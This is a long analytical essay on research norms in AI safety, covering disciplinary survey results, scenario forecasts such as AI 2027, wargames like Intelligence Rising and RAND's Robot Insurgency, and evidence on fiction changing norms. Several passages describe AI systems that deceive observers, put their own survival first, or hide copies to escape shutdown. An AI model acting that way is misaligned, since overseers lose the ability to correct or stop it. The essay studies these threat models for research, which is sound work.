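$$\text{gap} = 0.74 - 0.38L - 0.33F - 0.32T - 0.24G$$

where $L$ is 1 for a low-risk scenario, $F$ is 1 for a future one, $T$ is 1 for a technical researcher, $G$ is 1 for a governance researcher, and each is 0 otherwise. For a risk that is both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers therefore rated human methods 0.74 points higher than non-human ones. Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points smaller, which leaves them at 0.42. So the −0.32 does not mean that they rated human research below automated tests. (The estimate for governance researchers could easily be due to chance.)

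For extinction, a high-risk future scenario, the same formula implies a gap of 0.41 for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09, or practically no preference, for technical researchers. The formula applies the same technical discount to all four scenarios, so it cannot show whether technical researchers are especially doubtful about human methods when the subject is extinction.

The extinction options also show a problem with using this survey to measure developer-centricity. The human methods involved consulting red-teamers and the teams that deploy AI, who are mostly insiders. A respondent could give both a top rating while thinking that nobody outside the industry has anything to add.

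Technical researchers also reported collaborating across disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers. But all of these results come from an unusual group, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring these disciplines together. About 71% of respondents worked in academia and only seven worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about company staff. Bo and colleagues think they missed some of the people most skeptical of human research, in which case the true differences would be larger.

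### Cost, preference or norm?

Technical researchers may avoid human studies because of a norm or for reasons of their own, such as cost. Bo and colleagues came closest to separating the two when they asked what had held people back from doing research with human participants. Answers ran from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

| Obstacle | Technical researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
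| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Doubts that it is useful or robust | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Concern about getting published | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Concern about career | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Time and money were the biggest obstacles. Concerns about publication and careers, the closest thing here to fear of disapproval, were the smallest. Technical and sociotechnical researchers reported equal trouble from doubts about usefulness (both averaged 1.1), but technical researchers were much less sure how to carry out a human study (1.9 against 0.87). On these figures, training and funding would probably do more for human research than reflection on norms.

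Studies of people working with AI can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under a thousand dollars, while another had to abandon a study of people working with AI, budgeted at $300,000, after losing a grant. These are two people's figures rather than averages, but the difference helps explain why a researcher might run a benchmark instead.

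However, a low average can hide a norm that strongly affects a few people. A researcher who never wanted to study people would also truthfully report that career worries had no impact. Some interviews do show the expectations that a norm requires. A student in a theoretical group avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "'woman' research", and said "I want to be accepted as a theoretical researcher". Another student, whose advisor cared only about improving benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Both students were responding to what they believed others would think of them, and the second was hiding a private opinion.

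Respondents in every discipline also said that they would value doing more human research than they do. This could be because researchers each underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, as the ten software maintainers did, or because everyone agrees openly but nobody has the time. Bo and colleagues did not report asking technical researchers how they think their colleagues rate human studies, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

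### Who has authority

Open source maintainers both judge contributions and decide what goes into the software, whereas in AI safety different groups do these two jobs.

A safety researcher's standing depends heavily on the opinion of other safety researchers. In a 2024 study, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues described the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), they looked at four places where this community sustains itself: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Only some of this relates to building AI, and a person can earn respect in these communities with a forecast or a philosophical argument.

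According to Transformer, new members of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on the related forum LessWrong. Having a job in AI alignment is not enough. This resembles the open source belief that people earn merit by doing things, and it has a similar weakness, because existing members decide which things count. But the forum's insiders are people whose writing other insiders admire, whether or not they build AI.

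Funders have authority too, since a grantmaker who prefers interpretability research to interview studies can influence what hundreds of researchers work on. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Still, calling funders' influence "developer-centric" would stretch the term.

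Decisions about releasing models fit the developer-centric description much better. AI companies make these decisions under their own safety frameworks, which they design internally rather than through public consultation, as Silva and Oduro point out. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not require a company to act when its model discriminates. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

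Many safety researchers are critical of these companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts, who were not a representative sample, were asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Common answers included being too insular, ignoring policy, and supporting the leading AI companies in a way that encouraged a race. Four experts emphasized recklessness or carelessness by developers when describing how AI could cause extinction. Other members of the community have joined protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions a Stop the AI Race protest where Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke.

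So deference to developers is probably not a norm across AI safety communities as a whole, though it could be one inside particular companies. People who criticize developers may still share the other assumptions. For example, someone who protests outside an AI company's offices may believe that the danger lies in the model and that only technical work could remove it.

### The case for a technical focus

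Users are the best source of evidence about the usability of open source software. If they cannot find the save button, the interface has failed, whatever the developer thinks. AI safety is different because using a system every day gives nobody special knowledge of how it would behave unobserved. If an AI system behaved well whenever people were watching but would pursue different goals given the chance, its users would still say in interviews that they were happy with it.

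Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this way of thinking to a 1960 essay, older than the field itself, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried that increasingly capable machines would come to dominate people. On this view, the danger comes from the machine's capabilities, regardless of how users interact with it, so it makes sense for safety methods to focus on the model.

The possibility of deception supports interpretability research much more than it supports benchmark scores. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that many researchers want to understand models from the inside because observing behavior may not be enough to rule out deception. Benchmarks also measure behavior, and a system that would fool its users might fool an automated test as well. More than a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample analyze models' internals, but nearly all of them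 rely on automated metrics.

Some of the most technical proposals also depend on facts about people. Scalable oversight is research on how humans could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges who won. Analyzing the model alone cannot show whether people reliably pick the right winner, because that also depends on human judgment. Hazards such as manipulation can't be assessed from the model alone either, because they depend on how people respond to it.

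Researchers also have good reasons to distrust some human studies. Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained about badly controlled trials and vague measures of concepts such as trust. One pointed out that companies update models too often for researchers to test every version on people. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which means adding human participants to make research look valid without doing the study properly. If a safety community required a user study in every paper, many of those studies could easily be poorly done.

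Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want safety and ethics researchers to work together on shared problems, but they accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis could dilute. This is a reasonable defense of specialization, but it is weaker when specialists also decide what counts as serious safety research for everyone else.

Little of the conference research directly concerns the catastrophes that are supposed to justify it, which is a problem for the defense. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, on deceptive behavior, biological risk, control of untrusted models and tests for dangerous capabilities. The share is probably higher across the field, because their sample excludes company reports and preprints, and interpretability research may help with deception without being classified under it. Even so, the defense has to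 be made separately for each kind of technical work, because the seriousness of extinction does not by itself justify another benchmark.

### How far the analogy goes

Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues could build their fictional societies around one relationship, between developers and the designers whose work developers undervalue. The outsiders in AI safety belong to more varied groups, so a fictional society that gave social scientists more say in what counts as evidence could still give governance researchers no more influence over releases.

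| Open source role | Closest role in AI safety | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who write the software | Technical researchers, and engineers who train models | Many technical researchers build no products, and some oppose the companies that do |
| Maintainers who decide what goes in | Company leaders for releases; funders, reviewers and respected peers for research | No single group holds both kinds of authority |
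| Designers whom projects sideline | No single group: social scientists, ethics researchers, governance researchers and others | They want different things, and many have their own fields and conferences |
| Users who struggle with the software | People who use AI systems | They can report bad experiences, but cannot tell whether a model is hiding something |
| People who never use the software | The general public | Poor usability rarely affects them, but a catastrophe would |

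## Which imagined futures do AI safety researchers already use?

AI safety researchers already write stories about the future and act them out together. Many of the stories are scenario forecasts, detailed accounts of how the future might go that the writers offer as plausible and can check against events. Researchers act out scenarios in tabletop exercises, facilitated games in which players take on roles and make decisions as events unfold. These researchers therefore already take some fiction seriously, but they mostly use it to anticipate danger or test plans. Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues wanted the fictional societies Husia and Reetar to make people reconsider their own community.

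### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The story is mainly about two invented AI companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, and their governments. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. Eventually its system Agent-4 makes that research 50 times faster, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether Agent-4 has the intended goals, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, only one of which is disastrous for humanity, depending on what the governments and other powerful groups choose to do.

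The forecasters keep comparing the scenario with events. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, would arrive in mid-2027. They thought their early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They thought the mid-2026 chapter was less accurate because, unlike in the story, the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and real American companies were less secure than OpenBrain. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure this.

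The forecasters have also revised their personal predictions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, recalls expecting a similar but slightly stronger milestone in 2030, while the project's model at the time gave December 2028. So not everyone involved thought the pace of *AI 2027* was the most likely one.

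The mid-2026 update also uncovered an assumption. The forecasters had not settled whether they were predicting when milestones would actually arrive, allowing for governments slowing AI down, or when they would arrive if development went as fast as technically possible. Their published material implied the first, but some of them had been assuming the second, which they chose after discussing it. This fits the definition of critical reflection quite well, and it came from the routine work of updating a forecast. However, the assumption was about what they were forecasting, not whose problems or evidence should count. Checking a scenario against events can show that its milestones are late, but it is unlikely to show that a different scenario deserved as much attention, because forecasters can only grade the predictions they made.

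### Playing the scenario

The project also runs *AI 2027* as a tabletop exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing it with about a dozen people. Adler played the AI, while others played the US president, the chief of staff, and the entire AI safety ecosystem. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set by *AI 2027*. Players could choose how their characters responded.

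Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, so the organizers did not decide in advance whether it would be dangerous. The dice produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity, and Adler had to work out how such a system might succeed. This could be a form of defamiliarization, since safety researchers usually look for signs of deception from the outside. But Adler already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as we want, so the exercise probably gave Adler a new view of a familiar danger. The evidence is also one person's account, and we can infer little about how colleagues work from a change in how one player thinks about risk.

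Having one player represent the whole AI safety community makes sense in a game about governments and companies, but it leaves that player with no colleagues to disagree with. The disputes described earlier, such as whether interviews count as evidence or whether bias belongs in AI safety, could come up only if this player raised them.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise, which its designers began developing in 2018. It usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its actions without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then resolves them all together. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it has to neglect something. It also divides its research effort across a "technology tree" of AI advances and their prerequisites. The facilitator tracks each team's budget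 and its soft, hard and cyber power.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come from structured questioning of the game's three senior facilitators, who reported that companies in the games generally ended up racing one another. The companies emphasized safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) adds that governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader.

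The race is weak evidence about real companies because the designers built race-like conditions into the game. The difference between what the players' companies said and did is more interesting, since no rule required it. But players may have been acting out what they already believed about technology companies. The facilitators are also recalling a game they helped develop, and they could easily remember best the sessions that fit their expectations.

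None of this measures how the game affected its players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that it exposed participants to the complexities of governing AI, but they leave the evaluations of participants to a separate publication. One of the game's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Playing it might give a new concern to a policymaker who had never considered those risks, but it would mostly confirm the existing concern of a safety researcher who had worked on them for years.

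### Crises, vignettes and hopeful worlds

The research organization RAND runs shorter exercises about sudden emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and participants assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

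If China had launched the attack, players wanted to deter it, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to contain the AI. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a way to find out quickly who or what was responsible. RAND turned such discussions into lists of unresolved issues, missing capabilities and plans that the government should prepare. Players treated the public mainly as something to manage. In the two runs where they discussed how people would react, they first wanted to prevent a panic, and only later considered what people might do to protect themselves.

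Other projects have asked people to write their own imagined futures. In 2021, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop where participants wrote vignettes (short histories of a future with advanced AI) and others criticized the implausible steps in them. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forerunner of *AI 2027*, for this workshop. A later scenario forecasting workshop gave participants a similar task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a contest for hopeful visions of 2045. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can), had existed for at least five years without leading to a dystopia or a major war. They submitted timelines, short stories and other media.

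| Format | Do its makers aim for plausibility? | Protagonists | What stays fixed | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* exercise | Yes | Governments, an AI system and others with influence over AI | The pace of AI progress | Decisions that lead to an ending |
| Intelligence Rising | Yes | States and technology companies | Conditions resembling a race, and the technology tree | Policy actions and research choices |
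| RAND exercises | Yes | US national security officials | The crisis, with most of today's politics and technology | Advice to the president |
| AI Impacts vignettes | Yes | Whoever the writer chooses | Very little | Future histories and criticism of them |
| Worldbuilding contest | Yes, within hopeful limits | Whoever the entrant chooses | AGI exists and the world is doing well | Timelines, stories and media |
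| Husia and Reetar | No | A new designer and a new developer | Each society's values and institutions | Reflections on their own community |

The difference in protagonists is probably the one that matters most for norms. Fiona and Alex are newcomers who have to find out how their societies treat designers, and the reader finds out with them. Presidents and company leaders rarely decide whether a colleague's interview study counts as serious research, so a story about them can raise hard questions about war and treaties without showing a safety researcher's ordinary working life. Forecasting could still portray that life, since the vignettes and the contest let writers choose other characters.

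Every story needs some fixed assumptions, because players who had to debate how fast AI would progress might never discuss what to do about it. But if the exercises repeatedly start from fast progress and international rivalry, researchers get little practice imagining what would change if either assumption were wrong.

### What changes when the roles change?

An exercise for animal advocates offers a partial test. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how the organization ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it around animal welfare. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played the new version in Warsaw in September 2025. It added roles for meat producers, companies developing alternatives to meat, advocates, funders and the media to those for governments and AI companies. The game lasted three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing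 an AI system for managing caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

With the new roles, problems came up that probably wouldn't have in a game about a president and an AI company. The US banned cultivated meat in the first round, and American meat producers built AI systems to compete with China's. Advocates organized a strike by vegan employees at an AI company, which worked until the company achieved AGI and no longer needed them. Some advocates and meat producers began to agree on how to measure welfare inside the automated farms, but the effort lost momentum because no law or retailer required anyone to use the measurements.

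The ending hardly changed. The US and China moved toward war, and concerns about food supplies overrode concerns about animals. One participant found it striking that both versions of the animal game had ended this way. This could mean that rivalry between great powers would overwhelm everything else. It could also come from the starting scenario, in which AI companies kept accelerating regardless of what the advocates did, and from players expecting such a rivalry. The organizers said that if they ran it again, they would make players focus more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Varying the starting conditions while keeping the same roles would help separate these explanations.

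The participants nonetheless questioned their own movement. One concluded that ordinary campaigning had no time to work, and another that the movement should stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years. Their strategy looked strange to them under assumptions that are familiar in AI safety but were new to their planning. A similar exercise for AI safety researchers would need assumptions from outside the field. It would also need to allow for disagreement, because the advocates might have been wrong to give up on a strategy after one afternoon in a world someone else designed.

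The game had many roles, but nobody played the animals. People who could speak for them took part, but they represented organizations with their own funding and reputations to protect. A game about AI safety could similarly add a campaigner or a journalist without giving a role to anyone who lives with an AI system's effects. HvA, a university of applied sciences in Amsterdam, added an environmental activist and an investigative journalist to its AI game for thirty people in 2024, but the five teams still played major powers and technology companies.

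### Asking people what future they want

*AI 2027* is mainly about what might happen, whereas the workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) began with what people wanted. Participants pictured the world they would like to live in ten years from now, then worked backward to the actions that could bring it about, and finally to research questions. Seventy-five people registered, from universities, companies, nonprofits, foundations and governments. Participants worked in groups of seven to nine, and the organizers did not seek consensus, because doing so can discourage people from expressing minority views.

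Participants wanted fairly similar futures, with shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control of AI and a healthy environment. They differed on how to get there. Some proposals would legally require companies to open their models, while others would restrict openness where it could cause harm. The researchers identified four such tensions, including whether openness is valuable in itself or only as a means.

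The researchers found these tensions mainly by comparing incompatible proposals, and less by observing open arguments. This resembles the "soft conflicts" that Cheon and colleagues saw among students designing robots. Not seeking consensus seems to have kept disagreements in the workshop's notes, but it didn't necessarily make participants confront one another's views.

The workshop also had its own assumptions. More than half of the participants came from universities and about 15% from industry, and the organizers invited people with experience in open source or in areas such as human rights and equity. Participants treated openness as a foundation of the world they wanted. Anyone who believed companies should keep their most capable models closed, to stop terrorists from using them, would have had to argue against that starting point. So imagining desirable futures does not automatically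 free a group from its usual beliefs, even when the organizers try hard to include different people. But the workshop did give participants time to say what they want AI to be for, which the *AI 2027* exercise mostly does not.

### Do scenario forecasts question assumptions or rehearse them?

The AI Futures Project would probably ask the workshop's participants what happens next in their preferred world. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make things better. For example, supporters of an appealing proposal such as democratic, multinational development of AGI may have no idea how it would work in practice. Writing the story would force them to supply the details or notice that they had none.

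The method requires the writer to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its own interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty that survives only because a government ignores an easy chance to cheat is a weakness in the story. Other people can then test the story by changing a detail, such as giving the head of an AI company a secret wish to become a dictator.

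The forecasters wanted the US and China in their scenario to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing it, they realized that the countries would need technology to verify that both were keeping the agreement, and much of it did not exist. They added an earlier crash program to develop it, and report that this also changed their current policy priorities. This is good evidence that writing a scenario can expose a gap in a plan, although it comes from people who favor the method.

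Scenario scrutiny can also challenge widely shared goals. The post quotes the writer Gwern asking what a country that wins the race to AGI would then do. Would it sabotage its rivals, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of economic growth before they caught up? People who treat winning as the goal may not have an answer. Critical design is supposed to raise questions like this, which make an objective that people repeat without much thought look incomplete.

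But a proposal can also fail because of the story chosen to test it. The forecasters ask how laws that make AI companies liable for harm would help when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. The laws do very little there, but they might do a lot in a story where the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts still have time to act. The forecasters accept this, and say that writing scenarios at least allows people to argue about which future is more plausible. That is a fair reply as long as people bring different futures. If everyone has the same race in mind, scenario scrutiny will improve their plans for it without leading them to ask whether they are preparing for the right danger.

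Some exercises are openly meant as rehearsal. *Rehearsing the Future* recommends tabletop exercises partly because they build "muscle memory" for decisions under pressure. This practice saves officials time if the emergency resembles the exercise. But it also makes people quicker to act on assumptions that critical reflection would require them to stop and examine.

The players' prior beliefs can even determine the result. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes a wargame in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down around the world. They still decided they had lost, because copies of a very intelligent AI had hidden on a few computers during the few months the shutdown took. The players largely agreed that it would probably find some way to regain power, perhaps one they would never think of. They may be right, but the game could not have tested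 this belief, because they used it to decide who won.

The forecasters acknowledge several of the risks, warning that writers can become attached to one scenario, become overconfident, or find a future more likely because they have described it in detail. They recommend writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and looking for policies that work in most of them. This would help most if the scenarios differed in more than dates and the balance of power. Also varying whether AI progresses quickly, whether the main danger comes from the model or its owners, and who gets to stop a release would test far more of the field's assumptions.

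The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Although the scenario changes the date, the project's researchers still hold that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

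One reader who commented on the announcement called the scenario the most detailed they had seen, but pointed out that it seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028. The reader added that it leaves out the possibility of the US government simply taking over the AI companies. Writing the scenario out in detail had not led the forecasters to state these assumptions, but it gave someone with a different view of politics something specific to object to.

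## Can fiction change a group's norms, or only a reader's thoughts?

The best evidence that fiction can affect norms comes from a radio soap opera. Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a drama about two fictional communities. A land shortage and government favoritism turn them against each other, and the more prosperous one comes under attack. Some characters from both communities speak out against the leaders who want violence, and a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Censors would not have allowed the drama to name Hutus and Tutsis, but its story follows their history.

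### A year of listening in Rwanda

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama in twelve communities. She paired communities that were similar in characteristics such as education and housing, then randomly chose one in each pair to hear the reconciliation drama while the other heard a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants visited each group with a stereo, played four 20-minute episodes and shared drinks. Because both sets of communities had the same kind of visits and the same amount of entertainment, differences between them should come from what they heard.

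The drama hardly changed listeners' personal beliefs. It taught that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that traumatized people can recover. After a year, people who heard the reconciliation drama were no more likely to believe any of this than people who heard the health drama, and they were somewhat less likely to believe in recovery from trauma. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they have lived through. One participant remembered that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain", although the drama taught that it builds up gradually.

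The drama did affect answers to questions Paluck classed as measuring social norms. Listeners to the reconciliation drama were more likely to say that people should voice disagreement and talk about painful experiences. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of listening lowered that chance to roughly 40%.

Behavior changed too. At the farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and 14 cassettes of the program, and suggested that the group decide how to share them. In the health communities, the first speaker typically proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. In the reconciliation communities, somebody usually objected, for instance by saying that the group should manage the stereo itself. Observers counted one dissenting opinion across the six health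 communities and seven across the six reconciliation communities, with the same totals for comments about the group's ability to cooperate. These numbers are small, but participants thought the discussion was off the record, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers.

Paluck's questions about norms are weaker evidence than they seem, because most asked what participants would advise or thought people should do, which is closer to personal opinion. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm depends on what people believe others do and expect. The item most clearly about the neighbors, "There is mistrust in my community", showed no effect.

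A better sign comes from the focus groups, where researchers asked about trust again in front of other community members. People in both conditions had agreed in private that there was mistrust, but 39% of the health groups' comments in these discussions flatly denied it, compared with 7% in the reconciliation groups. So the drama seems to have made people more willing to say in public what they already thought in private. The ten software maintainers in the earlier example, who all secretly disliked their own rule, needed this kind of change.

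### Why it may matter that people listened together

Only 53% of Paluck's participants owned a radio, and most of the others listened with family and neighbors. Paluck thinks this was important. Unlike someone listening alone, a person who listens in a group learns that the neighbors have heard the program too, and can see how they react. At the end of one episode, a character said that people needed to tolerate and respect one another's ideas. A man in the audience called out "We should repeat those words!", which started a conversation. Everyone present then knew that he approved, and that the others knew it too.

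This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every community listened as a group. A test would have to compare group listeners with people who heard the same episodes alone. The content of the dramas must also have contributed something, because the health listeners discussed their drama about as much as the reconciliation listeners discussed theirs.

The content was also very different from speculative design. LaBenevolencija wanted to promote particular behavior, and its scriptwriters made the characters typical rural Rwandans, who use popular proverbs and worry about poverty and overbearing leaders. When such a character disagrees with a leader, listeners can take it as information about what people like them do. A fictional society such as Husia is supposed to be strange, and Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues hid which society they preferred. Someone who reads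 about Husia learns nothing about what real open source developers do or expect. If a group of AI safety researchers discussed a fictional society, they could learn about their colleagues only from the colleagues in the room.

Paluck also points out that campaigns may work best when they support ideas that are already gaining some support in a culture. Rwandans traditionally celebrated intermarriage and cooperation between neighbors, so the drama may have reminded them of something they valued. AI safety might offer a similar opportunity, since researchers in every discipline told Bo and colleagues that they would value doing more human research. A norm is probably easier to change when many people privately want to relax it than when they would defend it.

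### Smaller families on Brazilian television

The Rwandan experiment was carefully controlled but small. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) provides national evidence from Brazil, where soap operas showed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones. One television network, Globo, produced nearly all of these shows, and its signal reached different areas at different times. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children than women in areas without it. The effect was strongest among women of lower socioeconomic status and women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, who may have been deciding to stop having children sooner.

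This was not a randomized experiment, and Globo could have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. The economists report that this does not seem to explain the result. They also looked for evidence that the stories mattered, not just having a television on in the evening. The working paper *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008) reports that people in areas with the signal were more likely to name their children after *novela* characters, while the arrival of a rival network that relied on imported shows had no significant effect on fertility.

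So fiction can influence a decision as important as how many children to have, even when nobody organizes a discussion. But we cannot tell from census data whether a norm changed. Women may have come to believe that their neighbors would now accept a small family, or they may have seen small families on screen and wanted one. A couple can act on that wish by themselves, but a safety researcher who decides that interviews with nurses are good evidence still needs reviewers and colleagues to accept the resulting paper. Brazilian viewers also had years of exposure to these families, whereas the open source contributors had a single session.

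### How many people does it take to change a convention?

A single session will probably not persuade everyone in a group, so it matters whether a persuaded minority can bring the others along. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both partners the same face. Each typed a name for it, and both gained money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their partner's answer and did not know how big the group was.

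Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers had planted a committed minority in each group, whose members then all began entering a different name and stuck to it. In five groups this minority made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name. In the other five it made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the others adopted the new name every time. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one case adding a single person was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

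In a team of 20, four people make up 20% and five people make up 25%, so the experiment suggests that the team would need five. The researchers' model helps explain why one more person can matter so much. It assumes that people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters. Let $C$ be the number of committed members. While everyone else still uses the old name, each encounter gives an uncommitted member a $C/19$ chance of hearing the new one, since there are 19 possible partners. The chance that at least 7 of the last 12 names were new is

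$$P = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\left(\frac{C}{19}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{C}{19}\right)^{12-k}$$

This is about 0.5% for $C = 4$ and 1.9% for $C = 5$, so the fifth person makes an early switch more than three times as likely. Anyone who switches then repeats the new name to others, which makes them more likely to switch too. In the groups with smaller minorities, the few people who switched eventually went back to the old name.

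A group of 20 safety researchers might, by convention, accept claims about a model based on automated tests alone. On this account, to change that convention, five of them would have to ask for evidence from people at every internal review, and keep asking even as the other fifteen grew impatient.

Five holdouts might not be enough. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, each match or mismatch was worth ten cents and players could not tell who their partner was, according to the supplementary materials. The committed minority was also working for the researchers and had nothing to lose. In a team of 20 with five holdouts, each holdout would initially disagree with 15 of the other 19 members. A researcher who disagreed with that many colleagues could lose a promotion or a co-author, and would probably give up sooner than someone following an experimenter's instructions.

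Members of a real team also differ in influence. An advisor who cares only about benchmark scores, like the one a student described to Bo and colleagues, might outweigh five teammates, though a sympathetic advisor might change the convention almost alone. A researcher also cares about the opinions of reviewers, funders and future employers, who may never have met the team. If the opinions of 200 people matter to a researcher, five teammates are only 2.5% of them.

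The biggest difference may be that one name for a face is as good as another, while safety researchers have reasons for relying on tests, such as cost and reproducibility, and those reasons may be good. Centola and colleagues simulated people who valued the old convention twice as much as the new one, and found that a committed minority could still overturn it. But the simulated people cared mainly about matching one another. A researcher who thinks interviews produce worse evidence has no reason to switch just because a quarter of the team has.

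Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough when people preferred the new convention twice as much as the old one. So if fiction made many researchers privately dissatisfied with a norm, a few people acting openly might be able to change it. This depends on whether a story can change the private opinions of people who already know a lot about AI.

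### Do stories and arguments change minds about AI?

The closest test with AI experts is a survey reported in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four short texts. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was a neutral WIRED article that did not mention extinction. The others were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

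Participants became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the neutral article. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field interprets this as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text does not change.

That may be true, but the test was too small to show it. Only 87 participants got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text if evenly divided, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about 9% of the original respondents were AI safety researchers. The scenario was also a case for taking AI risk seriously. Readers of a fictional society would instead have to think about how their own field works, and their views on that could be easier or harder to change.

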